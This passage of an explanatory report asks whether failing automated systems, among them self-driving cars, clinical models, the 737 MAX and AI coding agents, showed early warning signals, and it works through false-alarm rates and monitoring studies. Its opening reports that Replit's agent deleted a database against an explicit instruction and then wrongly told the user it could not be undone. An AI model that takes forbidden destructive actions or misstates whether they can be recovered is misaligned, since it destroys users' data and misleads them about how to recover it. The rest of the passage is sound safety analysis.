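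The deletion is weak evidence about the agent's confidence because it went against an explicit instruction. The agent's next mistake is more relevant. It told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it, according to The Stack. But Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that restored an earlier version of a project, including its database.

The answer Lemkin received came with no confidence percentage. A low one would have helped only if it had led him or the agent to check the documentation. A user who accepted the answer might have given up on data that was still recoverable, or made changes that complicated the recovery.

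## Could the systems' own signals have flagged these failures?

Warnings are easy to find in the record once people know how an accident ended. The failed command in the Gemini CLI case and the changing labels in the Tempe crash both look like warnings. But such signals help only if they stand out from the system's ordinary output and lead to action in time.

### Rules for a fair test

Researchers can run a proposed alarm over recorded data to find out what it would have done. A fair test of this kind follows four rules:

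1. Use only signals that existed at the time. An alarm for the Tempe crash cannot rely on the later knowledge that the object was a pedestrian.
2. Fix the threshold before looking at the failure. Anyone who knows how often a label changed can invent a rule that goes off at exactly that number.
3. Count the alarms during uneventful operation. An alarm that never stopped would have "predicted" every accident.
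4. Allow time for a response, whether from a person or from the machine.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a system checks for danger 100,000 times, and only one of those checks comes just before a dangerous event. Its alarm goes off in 90% of the checks that come just before a dangerous event and in 1% of the others.

| | Moments | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1 | 0.9 |
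| Uneventful | 99,999 | about 1,000 |

Only about 1 alarm in 1,100 is real. If the system checks once a second, the 100,000 checks take about 28 hours, and a false alarm comes every 100 seconds on average. Even if the system caught every dangerous moment, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 111,000. In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs, so a driver would notice fewer separate warnings than one every 100 seconds.

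A false alarm rate of 1% is realistic for current research. *LSRE* (2025) describes a detector of risky driving situations that wrongly flagged 8.29% of video frames during 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. A filter that smoothed out brief fluctuations cut this to 0.98%. Such filters usually delay the alarm because they wait for a signal to persist.

### Predicting when a driver will take over

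Crashes are too rare to provide much test data, so researchers often study disengagements, moments when the driver takes over from the software or the software gives up control.

Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion*, trained two models to predict disengagements, using recordings from BMW test cars. One used camera images to recognise difficult scenes such as crowded intersections, and the other used data about the car's own state to catch sudden braking or swerving. They then averaged the two models' estimated probabilities. On 14 hours of autonomous driving, the combined system predicted disengagements seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a false alarm rate of 20%.

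Seven seconds is long enough for many drivers to respond, but the false alarm rate is far too high for a warning about rare events. In the example above, that rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms for each dangerous moment.

The test data also seems to have contained far more driver interventions than ordinary driving would. The team analysed around 2,500 situations in which the driver had to intervene, according to *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, a statement from the researchers' university, the Technical University of Munich. If all of those came from the 14 hours of recordings, drivers intervened about every 20 seconds, so the recordings were probably selected clips.

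Related work suggests that a signal exists well before the driver acts. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* predicted failures up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy, using only the car's state and the number of objects it had detected. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* instead used the car's planned paths and data from more than 2,600 disengagements over more than six months of test drives.

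These methods are less suited to novel conditions. TUM acknowledges that the system can predict a problem only if similar situations have occurred before. It might learn that the car often fails at a certain kind of intersection, but it has no examples of failures that test drivers haven't yet encountered.

In *Arguing Machines* (2017), Fridman, Ding and colleagues trained a second neural network to steer, using video from 16 Teslas, and compared its steering with Autopilot's. The data covered 420 hours of Autopilot driving and 6,500 disengagements. Their alarm went off when the two systems' steering differed by an average of more than about 3.3 degrees over one second. It predicted whether a disengagement would follow within five seconds with 90.4% accuracy.

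That figure comes from a lenient test. Fridman and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the fewest errors in the results they reported. They drew test samples evenly from periods with and without disengagements, although most driving has none. The disengagement periods also included the second after the driver or the software disengaged Autopilot, which was too late for a warning to help. The paper's abstract describes the 90.4% differently, as the share of difficult disengagements that the method predicted.

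The five seconds before each of the 6,500 disengagements add up to about 2% of the 420 hours, which allows a rough correction. If the alarm was wrong 9.6% of the time both before disengagements and during uneventful driving, only about one in six of the seconds it flagged would have come just before a disengagement. It would also have given false alarms for nearly a tenth of all driving time.

Fridman and colleagues added the second network to the car, so their study tests a check that Tesla could have built, not a signal Autopilot already had. They also ran it live in a Tesla, where it could display a disagreement in less than 200 milliseconds. They reported that it seemed to warn the driver of difficult situations during an evening rush hour, but this demonstration did not include a count of false alarms.

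### Alarms on simulated and recorded drives

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) comes closer to a fair test. Its alarm, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. When trained on normal driving, the network usually rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar scene. The researchers used only normal driving to set the error threshold, so that about 5% of normal moments would cause a false alarm.

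They then ran 72 simulated drives with three driving programs on three tracks, in normal conditions and with changing light, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a success only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

| | Threshold set for 5% false alarms | Threshold set for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 77% | 56% |
| False alarms, normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
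| False alarms, changed conditions | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| Alarms in changed conditions that preceded a failure | 28% | 32% |

The false alarm rates are the share of uneventful periods, each about three seconds long, that set off an alarm. The figures are for one of the two designs, out of five, that performed best in these same results, so they may slightly overstate how well it works. The cars also failed 526 times, far more often than real cars would, which raises the share of alarms that preceded a failure.

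SelfOracle may have been detecting bad weather more than impending failures. Its predictions got only slightly worse when it had to make them earlier, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that the tracks contained so many unusual conditions that an alarm could go off at almost any time.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific alarm, RiskMonitor, on real driving data with four planners, programs that turn sensor data into a path for the car. RiskMonitor uses a planner's internal values and its predictions about other road users to estimate whether the planned path will bring the car within a metre of any of them in the next three seconds.

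The test used 50 minutes of recorded driving that the team had kept out of training. The recorded car did not follow the planners' paths, so a "collision" meant that a planned path conflicted with where other road users actually went. At one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor caught 34% to 54% of these conflicts, depending on the planner. It caught 71% to 84% at one false alarm every 30 seconds.

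Xiong and colleagues do not claim this is good enough for real cars. A car in use might need to go an hour or more between false alarms, and 50 minutes of driving is too short to measure such a low rate. They also set the thresholds for these comparisons using the same 50 minutes.

The study gives some reason to prefer checking for a particular danger over measuring general uncertainty. On one planner, RiskMonitor had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.64 for repeated dropout. A simple rule that checked whether the predicted paths overlapped reached about 0.79. However, 11% to 21% of the conflicts involved an object that the planner had not detected, and alarms that depend on the planner's own outputs are weaker in those cases.

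Xiong and colleagues also connected RiskMonitor to a brake in a simulator, using thresholds chosen on separate scenes. Collisions fell from 63.9% to 23.7% of runs. But every scenario was designed to be dangerous, so needless braking carried no penalty.

An alarm can also become less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tested an alarm for conflicts between a driverless car's intentions and those of other road users, with a maximum false alarm rate set in advance. On uneventful city driving, the alarm stayed within that limit, at 0.34 false alarms a minute. On highway recordings from a different source, the rate was 7.5 a minute. The comparison is rough because the city figure comes from only two false alarms in less than six minutes, and the system sampled the two sets of recordings at different rates. Still, an alarm for novel conditions has to work in unfamiliar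 places, where its false alarm rate is hardest to predict.

### Drift monitors run over old hospital records

Researchers can replay hospitals' dated records to find out when a drift monitor would have gone off. The weekly sepsis-alert counts that Wong and colleagues published for 24 hospitals allow a simple version of this test.

A common rule raises an alarm when a number is more than three standard deviations above its average. The standard deviation measures how much the number usually varies. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with a sepsis alert averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. The rule would therefore have raised an alarm above about 10.3%.

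| Week, relative to the first case | Share of patients with an alert | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Week of the first case | 9.4% | No |
| 1 week after | 10.6% | Yes |
| 2 weeks after | 15.2% | Yes |
| 3 weeks after | 20.5% | Yes |

The hospitals would have had the decisive figure two weeks after the first case. The University of Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its own first case, so the rule might have given staff an extra week or two.

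These figures combine 24 hospitals, and the pattern was less consistent at the smaller ones, so a single hospital might have had a later alarm or more false alarms. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether an ordinary flu season would cross the limit. An alarm would have shown only that the alerts had changed, not that they were wrong.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a more sophisticated monitor on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model on patients from 2010 to 2018 to predict death in hospital within two weeks, then simulated its use in 2019 and 2020. The monitor compared the model's recent outputs with older ones, so it did not need to know which patients had died.

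The monitor found no shift when the researchers compared the whole pandemic with earlier data. When they examined 14 days at a time, it flagged April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. They had a good reason to choose 14 days, because the average hospital stay was just under two weeks. But they chose several other settings, including the threshold for retraining the model, by trying different values and keeping the best, which a hospital could not have done in early 2020.

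The monitor also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After those changes, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. When two hospitals upgraded another test, the monitor found no shift, possibly because the upgrade did not affect the model.

Subasri and colleagues report that, during the pandemic, retraining the model whenever the monitor went off raised its AUC by 0.44 compared with leaving it unchanged. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have fallen to 0.56 or lower, close to guessing. The same paper reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the model across various patient groups, so a drop this large needs independent confirmation.

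*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which studied chest X-rays as COVID-19 emerged, found that the ability to detect drift depended heavily on the number of images. Small hospitals may therefore find monitoring harder. The paper also found that tracking a model's performance was a poor substitute for monitoring its inputs.

### Tempe: about half a second to spare

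Uber's software changed its label for Elaine Herzberg several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before the car hit her. A rule that treated any object in the road whose label kept changing as a possible obstacle could have triggered the brakes 2.7 seconds before impact.

The car was about 52 metres from the point of impact, based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline. At a steady 45 mph (20.1 metres per second), it would have been 54 metres away, but it was about to slow for a turn.

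Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to build up, at 5 metres per second cubed, to its maximum of 7 metres per second squared. In that time the car would have travelled

20.1 × 1.4 − (5 ÷ 6) × 1.4³ ≈ 26 metres

and slowed to 15.2 metres per second. To stop from there, it would have needed another

15.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.5 metres.

The total is about 42 metres. That leaves about 10 metres, or half a second at 45 mph. If the car had kept a steady speed until it braked, the margin would have been 0.6 seconds.

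A computer can react in half a second. Uber's one-second delay would not have applied, because the car could still have stopped within its normal braking limits. If the rule had triggered a second later, the delay would have applied.

The next table gives the calculated impact speed if the car had started braking later, without any delay. The last column uses the faster build-up of braking force, 20 metres per second cubed, that Uber adopted after the crash. The calculation assumes that the car was not already braking and did not steer around her.

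| Braking starts | Distance left | Impact speed, limits in 2018 | Impact speed, faster build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds before | 52 metres | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 2.0 seconds before | 38 metres | 16 mph | Stops in time |
| 1.5 seconds before | 28 metres | 30 mph | 15 mph |
| 1.2 seconds before | 22 metres | 35 mph | 23 mph |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Even late braking would have reduced that speed, and the delay might have given her time to get out of the way.

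An alert to the operator would have been less reliable. She could brake harder than the software and stop from 45 mph in about 22 metres, so an alert 2.7 seconds before impact would have given her about 1.5 seconds to look up, understand the problem and brake. In the crash, she braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up, and 0.7 seconds after impact. With the same delay after an alert, she would still have hit Herzberg, but at a much lower speed. When the system had handed her control 19 minutes earlier, she took three seconds to take the wheel. With that delay, the alert would not have helped.

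By this calculation, the car had room to stop, but the rule may not have been practical. The idea of using unstable labels comes from hindsight. No published figures show how often Uber's software changed the labels of harmless objects. If it did so many times an hour, the car would have kept braking for no reason. The rule might cause fewer false alarms if it applied only to objects in the road that were getting closer to the car's path. Uber could have tested such a rule on its recordings of uneventful drives.

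### The 737 MAX: a comparison that Boeing added later

A check is simpler when two instruments measure the same thing. The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original version of its MCAS flight control software acted on only one at a time. In two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and stops MCAS from acting if they disagree too much.

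This check does well on all four rules. The second sensor was already on the aircraft. Engineers could have thought to compare the readings without knowing about the crashes, and the older Airbus A330 already compared three airspeeds. A false alarm does little harm, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The software can also stop itself without anyone having to respond within seconds.

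With only two sensors, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, so the computer's only safe option is to stop using both. A faulty sensor can still set off misleading cockpit warnings. Comparing the sensors also fails if both are wrong in the same way, as iced airspeed probes sometimes were on the A330.

### Verdicts on the main cases

The table below gives a judgment on whether a signal available at the time could have flagged each failure early enough to matter. Certainty is high if the record shows both the signal and what it would have changed, or shows that the system did flag the problem. It is medium if the signal is clear but its false alarm rate or effect is unclear, and low if important records are missing or the answer is mostly inference.

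| Case | Signal available at the time | Could it have flagged the failure? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | None known inside the satellite system | Probably not | Low |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | A probable change of classification as the aircraft's path changed | Possibly, if the crew had waited | Low |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Disagreement between airspeed readings | Yes, and it did, but the crew misunderstood the problem | High |
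| Change of diagnosis codes, 2015 | Sudden changes in the number of each diagnosis | Yes, within weeks | Medium |
| Williston, 2016, and Mountain View, 2018 | None in the published records | Unknown | Low |
| Tempe, 2018 | Unstable labels | Yes for an automatic brake, but probably too late for the operator to stop | Medium |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | The second angle-of-attack sensor | Yes | High |
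| Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan, 2018 to 2019 | None known before staff compared scores with outcomes | Probably not | Medium |
| Surge in sepsis alerts, 2020 | Share of patients with an alert | Yes, perhaps a week or two before Michigan's pause | Medium |
| Cancer mortality model, 2020 | Missing laboratory tests and fewer flagged appointments | Probably, within weeks | Medium |
| Instacart, 2020 | Items that shoppers could not find | Yes, and it did | High |
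| Zillow, 2021 | Resale prices | Only after Zillow had bought many more homes | Medium |
| Cruise, 2023 | The collision, which the car detected | Yes, if the software had kept the car still | Medium |
| Waymo and the towed pickup, 2023 | None published for the first car; the first collision for the second car | Unknown for the first car, possibly for the second | Low |
| Tesla crashes in poor visibility, 2023 onwards | Deteriorating camera images | Possibly in some crashes, with an earlier alert | Low |
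| Gemini CLI, 2025 | The failed command to create a folder | Yes, if the agent had checked that the folder existed | Medium |
| Replit's answer about recovery, 2025 | None published | Unknown | Low |
| San Francisco power cut, 2025 | The cars' requests for help | Yes, and it did, but staff could not keep up | High |
| Waymo and the Austin school bus, January 2026 | The car's question to a remote worker | Yes, and it did, but the worker gave the wrong answer | High |
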